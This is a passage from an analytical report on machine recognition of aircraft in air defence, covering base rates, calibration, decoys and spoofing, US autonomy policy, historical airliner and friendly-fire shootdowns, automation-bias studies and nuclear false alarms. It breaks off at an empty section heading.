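With 99% detection and a 1% false alarm rate, an alert multiplies the odds that an aircraft is a bomber by 99. On the ordinary day, this raises the odds from 1:999 to about 1:10, the 9% from before. If a crisis closes much of the airspace and the network tracks 20 bombers and 180 civilian aircraft, an alert raises the odds from 1:9 to 11:1. An alert from the same software is then right 92% of the time, which is enough to fire under the 90% rule.

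The crew doesn't know the true base rate, though. Alarming news may lead it to assume that one aircraft in ten is a bomber, when the airlines are still flying and the real share is one in a thousand. It would then believe an alert had a 92% chance of being right when the true chance was 9%. If no bombers are attacking, every alert about an attacker is false, however low the false alarm rate.

The false alarm rate may also rise in a crisis, because airliners take unusual routes and jamming degrades the radar's data. If it rises from 1% to 5%, only 69% of alerts are correct, even with 20 bombers among the 200 aircraft. A rate that testers measured in peacetime could therefore be too low when the crew starts to rely on it.

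### When the right answer is "unknown"

Most classifiers choose one label from a fixed list. If the list contains six types of bomber and ten types of airliner, a business jet will be labeled as one of those sixteen. The classifier draws boundaries between the types in its training data, and each side of a boundary extends indefinitely, so even an object unlike anything in training falls on one side or the other. Open-set recognition adds a distance limit and labels an object "unknown" if it is too far from every known type.

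Bapst, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested the idea at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, in *Open Set Recognition of Aircraft in Aerial Imagery using Synthetic Template Models*. They wanted to recognise a military aircraft for which they had a three-dimensional model but no photographs. As their main stand-in for such an aircraft, they used the C-130, a four-engined propeller transport. They downloaded a model of it, rendered one view from above, and shifted, turned, resized and blurred that view to make 2,000 training images. They tested on real aircraft cut from Google Earth images, including 221 C-130s, 166 American P-3 patrol aircraft, 15 Russian Il-38 patrol aircraft and 737 other aircraft.

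The software described each picture by the strength and direction of its edges, then reduced the description to 100 numbers. In their more successful method, it calculated for each number i the share F_i of training images that were closer to the average than the new image was. It then added up

S = Σ −log(1 − F_i)

For a true match, each term averages 1, so S averages 100. A different aircraft has many values of F_i near 1, which make S much larger, and the software rejects anything above a chosen limit. If the 100 terms are independent, S has a standard deviation of 10, and a score of 150 is a clear mismatch. If their average correlation is 0.1, the standard deviation is 33, and a score of 150 is not unusual for a true match. Bapst and colleagues corrected for such correlations. They weaken the combined evidence from several features, just as they do with several sensors.

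With training on the model, real C-130s scored closer to the synthetic template than other aircraft did, so a suitable limit could separate them. But their scores were far from those of the synthetic C-130s, so a limit based only on synthetic images would have rejected the real ones. Bapst and colleagues concluded that they needed some real images of the target to set the limit, and that building a robust open-set recogniser from synthetic data alone remained an unsolved problem.

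The method also couldn't separate the P-3 from the Il-38. The paper describes this as perhaps acceptable, since people also find the two hard to tell apart. It would not be acceptable for a decision to fire, because the P-3 is an American design and the Il-38 is Russian. Both descend from airliners, the P-3 from the Lockheed Electra and the Il-38 from the Il-18. An open-set classifier rejects aircraft that look unfamiliar, so it would not reject an airliner that looks like a known military type.

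These were overhead pictures of aircraft, and the features were hand-designed. A modern network might bring the synthetic and real scores closer together, but its developers would still need real examples to confirm that it had. Crews also have to treat "unknown" as a reason to keep looking, because treating it as "hostile" would make any airliner missing from the library a target.

### When 99% confidence means 9%

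A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the aircraft it labels with 90% confidence, 90% should have the correct label. Testers check this by grouping answers with similar confidence and comparing that confidence with the share of correct answers in each group. The US Air Force program disclosed in 2021 was badly calibrated on new data.

Good calibration in a test does not carry over to a sky with a different base rate. Suppose developers test a classifier on equal numbers of bombers and airliners, and it is right 99% of the time when it reports "bomber" with 99% confidence. Before an alert, the odds that an aircraft was a bomber were 1 to 1 in the test, but they are 1 to 999 in the earlier example. The stated odds of 99 to 1 therefore have to be divided by 999, which again gives a probability of 9%. The software could make this correction if someone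 supplied the true base rate, but a crew that sees "bomber, 99%" on a screen has no way of knowing whether it did.

Developers can also correct general overconfidence by scaling the network's outputs until its confidence matches its accuracy on a set of measured examples. The correction holds for conditions like those in that set, but it can fail with a new radar, an unfamiliar viewing angle or an unknown aircraft type.

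Calibration alone doesn't make a classifier useful, either. Software that gave every aircraft in the example a 0.1% chance of being a bomber would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone find the bombers.

### Decoys, tyres and borrowed identities

All of these rates apply only if the aircraft's operators are not trying to fool the classifier. An opponent can do that without tampering with the software, and the test results may then be irrelevant.

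Decoys are the best-documented method. American B-52s once carried the Quail, a small jet-powered drone built to resemble a B-52 on radar, and the US Air Force still uses air-launched decoys that imitate its aircraft. Suppose 20 decoys accompany the two bombers in the example, and a classifier with a false alarm rate of 1 in 9,000 mistakes half of them for bombers. Only 16% of alerts would be correct. Firing at a decoy wastes a missile and reveals the launcher's position, but it kills nobody, so this error is much less serious than shooting at an airliner.

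An owner can also alter an aircraft's surface. Satellite images from 2023 show car tyres laid across the wings and fuselages of Tu-95 bombers at Russia's Engels air base. Observers disagreed about whether the tyres were meant to protect against small drones or to confuse missiles that compare a camera image with a stored picture. In 2024 the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that tyres on the wings made it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. That supports the second explanation, but the remark came without test results, so the size of the effect is unknown. Tyres would affect only parked aircraft.

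An aircraft in flight can transmit another aircraft's identity. Modern civil transponders send a code assigned to the individual aircraft, but the signal contains no proof that the sender is entitled to it. In September 2020 China's foreign ministry said that American reconnaissance aircraft had posed as other countries' civil aircraft more than 100 times that year. A Beijing research group had published tracking data in which an American RC-135 appeared to switch to a code assigned to Malaysia. Such data can show which code a transmitter sent but not why, and the figure of more than 100 remains an allegation.

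Once crews suspect that military aircraft transmit false civilian codes, they trust a genuine airliner's code less. The laws of war forbid attacking while pretending to be a civilian, partly because the practice endangers real civilians.

### What American rules require

The main American policy on such systems is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It distinguishes autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Choosing a type of aircraft does not count as selecting a target, so a missile sent to attack any Tu-95 it finds would be autonomous. A classifier that labels a track for an operator, who then chooses to fire, would be part of a semi-autonomous weapon.

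Both kinds must undergo realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. The directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. After fielding a system, the armed forces must watch for changes in it or its surroundings that call for new tests. Testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the software with new data.

The directive sets no maximum false alarm rate. It calls for "sufficient confidence" and for the risk of unintended attacks to fall "to acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so a particular weapon may have a numerical limit. But the directive leaves officials to decide how much worse it is to fire on the wrong target than to fail to fire on a valid one.

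Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The exemptions include supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks. Some air defences could be exempt, although an error by one could destroy an airliner. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Exempt weapons must still pass the tests. The directive doesn't cover systems that are not weapons, so it probably doesn't apply to software that only searches satellite images.

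The Department of Defense has since added more detailed guidance. Its *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in realistic use, and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development. The department's testing office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components.

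In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office, which oversees this work, to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members (Defense One, *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, 2025). Former officials told Defense One that the cut might weaken the office's second opinions but would not necessarily affect safety. A year later, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.

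On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The memorandum calls for adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires testing, asks for standard test methods within 120 days, and defines robustness to include performance outside the intended operating conditions, which is where the classifiers in the vehicle tests did worst.

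A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to object to the pace. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an adversary might deliberately trigger such incidents in hastily fielded systems (Gallego, 2026). One of his questions is about targeting recommendations from software that only advises people, and a crew would probably use an aircraft classifier in this way.

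In late July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. That month the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that Congress had begun to write its own rules. The Pentagon can rewrite or waive the directive by itself, but a testing requirement in law would stay in force until Congress changed it.

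## Would better recognition have prevented past shootdowns?

Military missile strikes on five airliners between 1983 and 2024 killed 1,071 people. A correct label for the aircraft's type would probably have saved three of the airliners. The evidence is too weak to say whether it would have saved the other two, and in one of those cases the pilot who fired later claimed that he had recognised the aircraft as civilian and fired anyway. Several of those who fired also had to deal with a false heading, a false report of a dive or a command post that didn't answer. A correct label would not have removed these problems, though it might have outweighed them.

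### Korean Air Lines 007

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet Su-15 fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 flying from Anchorage to Seoul, and killed all 269 people aboard. The United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, reported in 1993 that the airliner's crew had flown almost the whole way on a constant magnetic heading without noticing that the autopilot was not following the planned route. An American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft had been flying near Kamchatka, and Soviet officers assumed the aircraft approaching Sakhalin Island was also an RC-135.

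The Soviet forces had few ways to check what the aircraft was. The pilot, Gennadi Osipovich, reported that he could see the target from about 5 km but could not make out its type in the dark. Someone suggested that four contrails would mean an RC-135, although a 747 also has four engines. The fighter sent a Soviet electronic identification query, which a Korean airliner could not answer. When the airliner climbed from 33,000 to 35,000 feet, the command centre took it for evasion. Nine minutes before the missiles hit, an officer said it might be a passenger aircraft. The order to destroy it was then repeated, with the comment that a passenger aircraft would not fly without lights. Osipovich later said the airliner's beacon had been flashing.

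Nobody called the airliner on the distress frequency. ICAO found that the command centres had not made exhaustive efforts to identify it, and that time had become the main concern because the aircraft was about to fly beyond Sakhalin.

A modern wideband radar could probably have corrected the mistake about the aircraft's type, since a 747 is about 70 metres long and an RC-135 about 41. Whether that would have stopped the attack depends partly on what Osipovich already knew, and he has given conflicting accounts. In January 1991 he told *Izvestia* that he had no idea the plane carried passengers and could not identify its type, because Soviet pilots did not study foreign civilian aircraft. Later that year he said on South Korean television that he had known he was firing at a commercial plane, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knew It Was KAL Jet, Soviet Pilot Tells TV*. In a December 1996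 interview, The New York Times' *Pilot Defends Shooting Korean Jet*, he said that he had flown 150 to 200 metres from the airliner, seen two rows of windows and recognised a civilian Boeing. "But for me this meant nothing," he said, because a civilian type is easy to convert for military use. He also said that he had not told the ground controllers it was a Boeing, and that they had not asked.

The 1996 version is hard to reconcile with the Soviet transcripts, which suggest that the pilot never came closer than about 4.5 km. At that distance, at night, he could hardly have counted rows of windows. He still insisted in 1996 that the airliner had been spying, so admitting that he had recognised a Boeing did not weaken his defence. But ICAO never managed to interview him and relied on the *Izvestia* articles for his account, so the earlier version isn't firmly established either.

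If the later version is true, the pilot identified the aircraft correctly, but this did not change the outcome. The officers who gave the order never received his identification. A correct label sent straight to the command centre would have supported the officer who had suggested it might be a passenger aircraft, and might have persuaded someone to try the radio.

An earlier case gives reason to doubt that better recognition would have been enough. In April 1978, another Soviet fighter fired on Korean Air Lines flight 902, a Boeing 707. *Case Study Korean Air Lines 902*, published on Code7700, a website for pilots, repeats an American account in which the Soviet pilot spent several minutes trying to convince his superiors that the aircraft was a civilian 707 and not an RC-135, but they ordered him to fire anyway. The two types are closely related, so his superiors may simply have distrusted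 his identification.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus A300 flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. This is the best documented of the five cases because the ship recorded its own data. Investigators could compare what each crew member remembered with what the consoles had displayed at the time.

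The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the airliner was climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor and transmitting a civilian code.

The F-14 label came from a single IFF reply, which an operator received soon after the airliner took off. The crew associated its code with Iranian F-14s. The operator had pointed his query at the airfield and had to move it by hand to follow the airliner, so the reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The code never appeared again. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the ship's operations room questioned the label.

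The false descent is harder to explain. When the airliner was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending and speeding up, though his own display would have shown it climbing. By the end he was shouting. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the reports on without checking his own console. The large screens the captain was watching did not show altitude in real time. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure of a story rejects data that don't fit it.

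The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes another possible cause. The ship's computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When the captain asked about the old number, he was told that the aircraft was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the American jet. Both errors could have occurred. Better training might help with the first, but the second needs a different remedy because it came from software that reused a track number during an engagement.

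A nearby frigate, the *Sides*, also had the airliner on radar. Its captain noticed that the plane was climbing steadily and not emitting a fighter's radar signals, and concluded that it was an airliner. He assumed that the *Vincennes* had better information and did not pass on his conclusion.

The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about which errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and that the crew would have treated it the same way. He also doubted that the reported descent had settled the decision to fire, but General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

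Crowe was considering what would have happened if the crew had not had the wrong label, not what would have happened if they had had the right one. Aegis, the ship's combat system, could not supply the right label, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. Today a radar might tell the two aircraft apart by length, because an A300 is about 54 metres long and an F-14 about 19. The airliner was also flying almost straight at the ship, the angle at which a range profile shows length best and the engine blades are most exposed.

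The captain would have had to weigh that label against several other signs. The aircraft had left an airfield shared with the military, 27 minutes after any scheduled departure. It was flying towards his ship, which was already fighting Iranian gunboats, and it did not answer repeated warnings. The crew had been told to expect trouble over the holiday weekend, possibly including suicide aircraft. But the captain had planned to fire at 20 miles and held off because he had no electronic evidence of an F-14, which suggests he would have taken contrary evidence seriously if it had reached him in time. He learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided, and the final decision took less than a minute.

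The investigation also lists ten civilian flights scheduled from Bandar Abbas that Sunday, and about one F-14 flight a day in the preceding week. Even allowing for other military aircraft at the airfield, the crew should have started from this base rate and assumed that a departing aircraft was probably civilian.

### Three airliners since 2014

On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17, a Boeing 777, over eastern Ukraine and killed 298 people. The Dutch Safety Board identified the weapon, and an international criminal investigation traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence and found it likely that the missile crew had meant to hit a military aircraft. Investigators have never publicly named the crew members, so the public doesn't know what they saw on their screens.

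Pictures of the launcher on the move show it without the separate search radar and command vehicle that normally accompany it. Its own radar could find and track a target but gave the crew little help in telling an airliner from a military transport. About 160 airliners crossed eastern Ukraine that day before the authorities closed the airspace. If the crew meant to shoot down a military aircraft, they would very probably have held fire had a classifier identified the target as a Boeing 777. But the people who sent the launcher into a busy air corridor without its usual equipment might not have fitted it with a classifier either.

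On 8 January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down Ukraine International flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran, killing 176 people. Hours earlier Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air-defence crews were expecting a reply. *Crash of Ukrainian Plane in Iran Was Caused by Wrong Air-Defence Settings* (2020), a Russian magazine article, summarises a report by Iran's civil aviation organisation. According to the report, the air-defence crew had moved their unit and failed to reset it. This left a heading error of 107 degrees, so an aircraft in the west could appear to be almost due north or south. By Iran's account, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and fired without permission. Canada, which lost 55 citizens, has criticised that account as incomplete.

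A recogniser based on range profiles could have worked despite the heading error. It uses the angle between the aircraft's course and the radar's line of sight, and that angle stays the same when the whole picture is turned by 107 degrees. The label "Boeing 737" would therefore have been as reliable as usual, and it would have contradicted the idea that the aircraft was a cruise missile. A comparison with flight plans would have failed because the airliner would have appeared in the wrong place. Recognition by signature might therefore have worked better than this simpler check, though resetting the launcher properly would have been easier than either.

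Investigators have established least about Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243, an Embraer 190 that was approaching Grozny in southern Russia on 25 December 2024. It then crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. The pilot first suggested a bird strike, according to Meduza's *Kazakhstan releases preliminary report on Azerbaijan Airlines plane crash* (2025). Kazakhstan's later interim report, covered in OC Media's *Kazakhstan's interim report finds 'warhead elements' caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*, concluded that warhead parts had presumably caused the damage but that nobody could establish where the warhead came from.

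Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that Russian missiles had exploded near the airliner while air defences were dealing with Ukrainian drones. Russia and Azerbaijan settled the matter in April 2026 (Petrova, 2026, *Russia and Azerbaijan Agree on Compensation for the AZAL Crash*). An unverified anonymous letter alleges that the missile crew had faulty communications equipment (Euronews, 2025, *New evidence suggests Russian forces shot down Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243*).

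If the crew mistook the airliner for a drone, a correct label should have prevented the launch. If the missiles were fired at an actual drone and exploded near the airliner, the crew may have labeled its target correctly. In that case, the remedy would have been to close the airspace earlier.

### Friendly aircraft, from 2003 to 2026

Armed forces also shoot down their own side's aircraft, which usually carry equipment meant to prevent this. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The established practice of relying on the automated settings made it worse.

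In the Tornado's case, the Patriot system classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's IFF did not reply, and the battery lacked a working link to the wider network that might have corrected the mistake. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. A correct classification would almost certainly have saved the two men aboard the Tornado.

The F/A-18 case was probably different. According to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, the battery fired automatically at the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist, and its missiles hit the F/A-18 instead. On his account, nobody had misidentified the aircraft, because it was not the intended target.

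Better equipment has not ended such errors. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. In a report published a year later, Navy investigators blamed insufficient joint training, weak internal checks and a lack of cohesion among naval units (Abraham, 2026, *Iran war*). On 2 March 2026, in the first days of the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters, whose six crew members all ejected safely.

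On 1 October 2026 the pilot of a Russian Su-35 reportedly mistook a Russian Mi-8 helicopter for a drone and shot it down, killing three people. The Insider's *Three killed after Russian Su-35 downs Mi-8 helicopter in Voronezh Region* (2026) cites Russian pro-war Telegram channels, one of them linked to the air force. On 4 December an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, after Iran launched drones and missiles at ships and American forces in the area. Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) reports that the F-16's pilot survived and the investigation continues.

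Iran flies neither F-15s nor F-16s, so a correct type label would have shown that none of those four American fighters was Iranian. An "Mi-8" label would have been less conclusive, since Ukraine also flies that helicopter, but it would have ruled out a drone. At least two of the 2026 incidents happened during or just after drone attacks. Drones give crews more hostile objects to handle and less time for each, and make it more tempting to assume that an unknown echo is another drone.

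### The causes compared

Several of these shootdowns resulted from more than one error, so the table has a column for each cause. "Unknown" means that investigators have not published enough to say.

| Case | Wrong type | Wrong track or heading data | Wrong inference of intent | Failed communication | Would a correct type label have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air Lines 007, 1983 | Taken for an RC-135 | None known | Climb taken for evasion | No radio call to the airliner | Possibly |
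| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Taken for an F-14 | False report of a descent | Approach taken for an attack | Warnings unanswered, *Sides* silent | Probably |
| Tornado, 2003 | Taken for a missile | None known | Taken for an attack on the battery | No IFF reply, no network link | Almost certainly |
| F/A-18, 2003 | None | False missile track | None | Unknown | Probably not |
| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 | Probably taken for a military aircraft | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Probably |
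| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Taken for a cruise missile | Heading wrong by 107° | Course taken for an attack | No contact with superiors | Probably |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Alleged | Unclear |
| Three F-15Es, March 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Probably |
| Mi-8, October 2026 | Taken for a drone | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Probably |
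| F-16, December 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Probably |

The last column is a judgement about events that did not happen. It assumes that the label arrived in time, that the crew believed it, and that they wanted to spare that type of aircraft. Korean Air Lines 007 and Iran Air 655 differ on the third assumption.

The odds calculation used earlier for bomber alerts makes the difference clearer. Suppose a commander is 95% sure that an aircraft is hostile, which is odds of 19 to 1, and will fire if the probability is above 90%. A classifier then reports "airliner", a label it gives to 99% of airliners and 1% of military aircraft. If the commander expects an attack only from a military type, the odds become

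19 × 0.01/0.99 ≈ 0.19

The probability falls to 16% and the commander holds fire. Now suppose the commander thinks, much as Osipovich said he did, that a civilian type can easily be a military one, and that half of all hostile intruders are converted airliners. The classifier would label about half of the intruders "airliner", so the odds fall only to

19 × 0.5/0.99 ≈ 9.6

That is still a 91% chance of a hostile aircraft, and the commander fires. The classifier was equally accurate both times.

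These crews believed they were looking at a reconnaissance aircraft, a fighter or a missile, and none is known to have mistaken an airliner for a strategic bomber. To prevent such errors, the software would mainly need to recognise airliners, which are the easiest aircraft to measure. The shortage of foreign military signatures, which Boulanin and James Johnson hoped GANs would relieve, was not the obstacle to preventing them.

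The cases can't show how often recognition fails, because they leave out every occasion when a crew identified an aircraft correctly and held fire. They also leave out most near misses. On 8 June 1988 the American warship *Halyburton* made a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai turn away, and nearly caused a collision with another airliner. That error appears in the records only because air traffic controllers complained. None of the investigations describes a crew that relied on a deep network to identify the aircraft, so they don't show how people would have treated its output.

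### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to such answers. They recruited about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Each participant used a set of visual features to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Participants completed five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten real rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and some or all of the features were obscured.

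After answering, most participants received advice attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They were told that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer. In a control condition, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. They switched slightly more often when the round was harder (by about 3.5 percentage points with AI advice) and when the AI was described as well tested (by about 1.7 points). People with the least background in AI switched 20% of the time, those in the middle 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that with more knowledge they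 learn when to question it.

A rate of 23% sounds modest, but many participants had no reason to switch because the advice agreed with them. With two possible answers, advice that is right half the time should contradict the first answer about half the time. If people changed their minds only when contradicted, they gave way in about 46% of disagreements. They were not very good at the task either, with 53% correct in practice, barely better than tossing a coin. If they did as well in the real rounds and gave way to right and wrong advice equally often, they would have resisted wrong advice only about 29% of the time:

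0.53 × (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.29

The standard worked out earlier is a false alarm rate of 1 in 9,000. If the software's own rate is 1 in 1,000, a crew has to catch eight of every nine false alarms to meet that standard. Catching 29% would lower the rate only to about 1 in 1,400.

This is a rough estimate about members of the public, and the experiment is limited as evidence on air defence. The switching rate doesn't measure automation bias directly, because switching is sensible when the advice is right. Every aircraft was military, so participants never had to decide whether one was an airliner, and no lives depended on their answers.

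A later experiment suggests that military personnel perform this task differently from the public, contrary to the argument Horowitz and Kahn gave for using a public sample. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) finds that people at the US Military Academy are better calibrated in their views of AI and less prone to automation bias than the general public. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for a missile crew under attack. The paper also warns that decisions made higher up could still bring flawed systems into use, even if individual operators are careful.

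The Patriot incidents fit that warning. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied them for the US Army and found causes well beyond the crews on duty. Patriot ran largely automatically, so its operators supervised a system they seldom had to correct. Their training consisted largely of routine drills and gave them little practice at noticing when the system was wrong. The Army as an organisation also trusted the automation too readily, although testers had seen Patriot misclassify aircraft before the war. Hawley recommended redesigning the operators' role and training them to judge the system's answers for themselves.

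### The argument for trusting the software

People who favour more automation can point to Iran Air 655. The ship's radar measured the climb correctly, but frightened people reported a dive. Crist wrote that the holiday warning, the recent arrival of F-14s at Bandar Abbas and the gunboat battle had influenced the officer advising the captain. A classifier working only from the radar echo would have used none of that information. It also would not have been tired, and could have repeated its measurement several times a second until the captain fired. Iran's operator in 2020 was also expecting an attack, and the Soviet officers in 1983 were thinking of an American spy plane before the fighter took off.

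This is a strong argument for an independent measurement, but human expectations can still bias the software. If a commander gives it too high a base rate, its alerts will be wrong in the same direction as the crew's judgments. Patriot's designers built in their own expectation of what a missile looks like on radar, and the Tornado matched it.

The *Vincennes* also shows that correct information can fail to help. The consoles displayed the altitude, but people acted on what they heard instead. The words "Airbus A300" would have been harder to misread than a changing number, but an officer convinced that he was facing an F-14 might still have dismissed them as a fault. Wood and colleagues note the related worry that decision-support software may strengthen both people's preference for acting over waiting and their trust in the machine.

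One way to avoid this is to let the software delay a shot when its label contradicts the crew's, until a second person has looked at the data. That would slow the response to a real attack, and the captain of the *Vincennes* had less than a minute. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended a simpler change, which was to find a way to show on the ship's large screens whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending". The radar had already measured this.

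## Does recognising bombers make nuclear escalation more or less likely?

None of the crews in those shootdowns could have started a nuclear war alone, and there is no public record of a government preparing for one because someone had mistaken an airliner for a bomber. Bombers arrive too slowly, and threaten too little of an opponent's arsenal at once, to force a decision within minutes as missiles can. Better recognition in air defence would therefore lower the nuclear risk only a little, mostly by preventing incidents that make a crisis worse. How the risk changes when recognition is used to attack parked bombers is harder to judge. In June 2025 Ukraine destroyed eleven Russian bombers on the ground and no nuclear escalation followed, but Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and hardly needed recognition software for the attack.

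In their SIPRI paper, Chernavskikh and Palayer call escalation deliberate if a state intends it, inadvertent if the state did not expect its action to cross a rival's threshold, and accidental if it results from a mistaken or unauthorised act. A crew that fires at an airliner by mistake risks accidental escalation, while a state that destroys a rival's bombers with conventional weapons risks inadvertent escalation.

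### How bombers differ from missiles

The United States, Russia and China can each deliver nuclear weapons with land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, a combination known as the triad. Bombers are the oldest of the three but no longer the most important. American bombers came off constant alert in 1991. Russia has about 60 strategic bombers, and roughly 590 of its 2,600 strategic warheads are meant for them. In peacetime those warheads stay in storage, about 200 of them at the bomber bases. According to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025), Russia could arm its bombers within hours or days, while loading its submarines to capacity could take months.

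A government can recall a bomber after takeoff, but not a ballistic missile after launch. It can therefore protect its bombers on a doubtful warning by sending them up to wait in the air, without committing itself to an attack. It can also use them to send a signal or carry out a conventional raid.

That flexibility makes their flights ambiguous. Russian bombers have fired Kh-101 cruise missiles at Ukraine for years, and the nuclear version, the Kh-102, looks almost the same. Even a perfect classifier could not determine from a close-up photograph of a Tu-95 and its missiles which version it carried. The United States removed the nuclear equipment from some of its B-52s to meet treaty limits, so identifying an aircraft as a B-52H doesn't establish whether it can carry a nuclear weapon.

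An observer can infer little about a crew's orders from the type of aircraft, either. In June 2025 American B-2s bombed Iranian nuclear sites with conventional weapons while other B-2s flew west across the Pacific as a diversion. An observer who correctly recognised the westbound aircraft would have been misled about where the attack was going.

### What stopped the false alarms

The best-known nuclear false alarms concerned missiles. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American warning centre in Colorado and at the Pentagon showed a large Soviet attack, because data from a simulated attack had entered the live system. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found that none had detected a missile, and ended the alarm after about six minutes.

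In June 1980 a cheap computer chip failed in the equipment that sent out warning messages. Routine test messages reported zero missiles detected, and the faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. But the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts, and the sensors again showed nothing, so the crews stood down. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

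On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely detected one American missile and then four more because sunlight was reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would use far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

Only the 1983 alarm resembles a classifier's mistake, because the sensor recorded something real and the software mislabelled it. Better recognition might have prevented it if the developers had thought to include sunlit clouds in the training data. It would not have helped in 1979 or 1980, when the data were false before any recognition began, since even a good classifier would have labelled the simulated missiles as missiles.

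There have been alarms about aircraft too. On 6 December 1950, during the Korean War, American officials heard that radar in Canada had picked up what seemed to be aircraft, whose course could bring them over Washington in two or three hours. Fighters took off, but Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, recalled in his memoirs that the objects disappeared and that the deputy defence secretary guessed they had been geese. Officials had time to wait, which they might not have had after a missile warning.

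A more dangerous case occurred on 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis. An American U-2 spy plane on a flight to the North Pole strayed into Soviet airspace over Chukotka, in the far east. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect it. Because of the crisis, the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. The U-2 got home safely. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy that such an intruder "could be easily taken for a nuclear bomber".

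A reliable label would have removed that fear, since a U-2 carries no bombs. But Soviet officers also had simpler evidence. There was only one aircraft, and it flew higher than any American bomber could.

These cases are mostly American because the United States has published more about its failures than other nuclear powers have. They can't show how often such alarms occur elsewhere.

### Whether a mislabelled airliner could start a nuclear war

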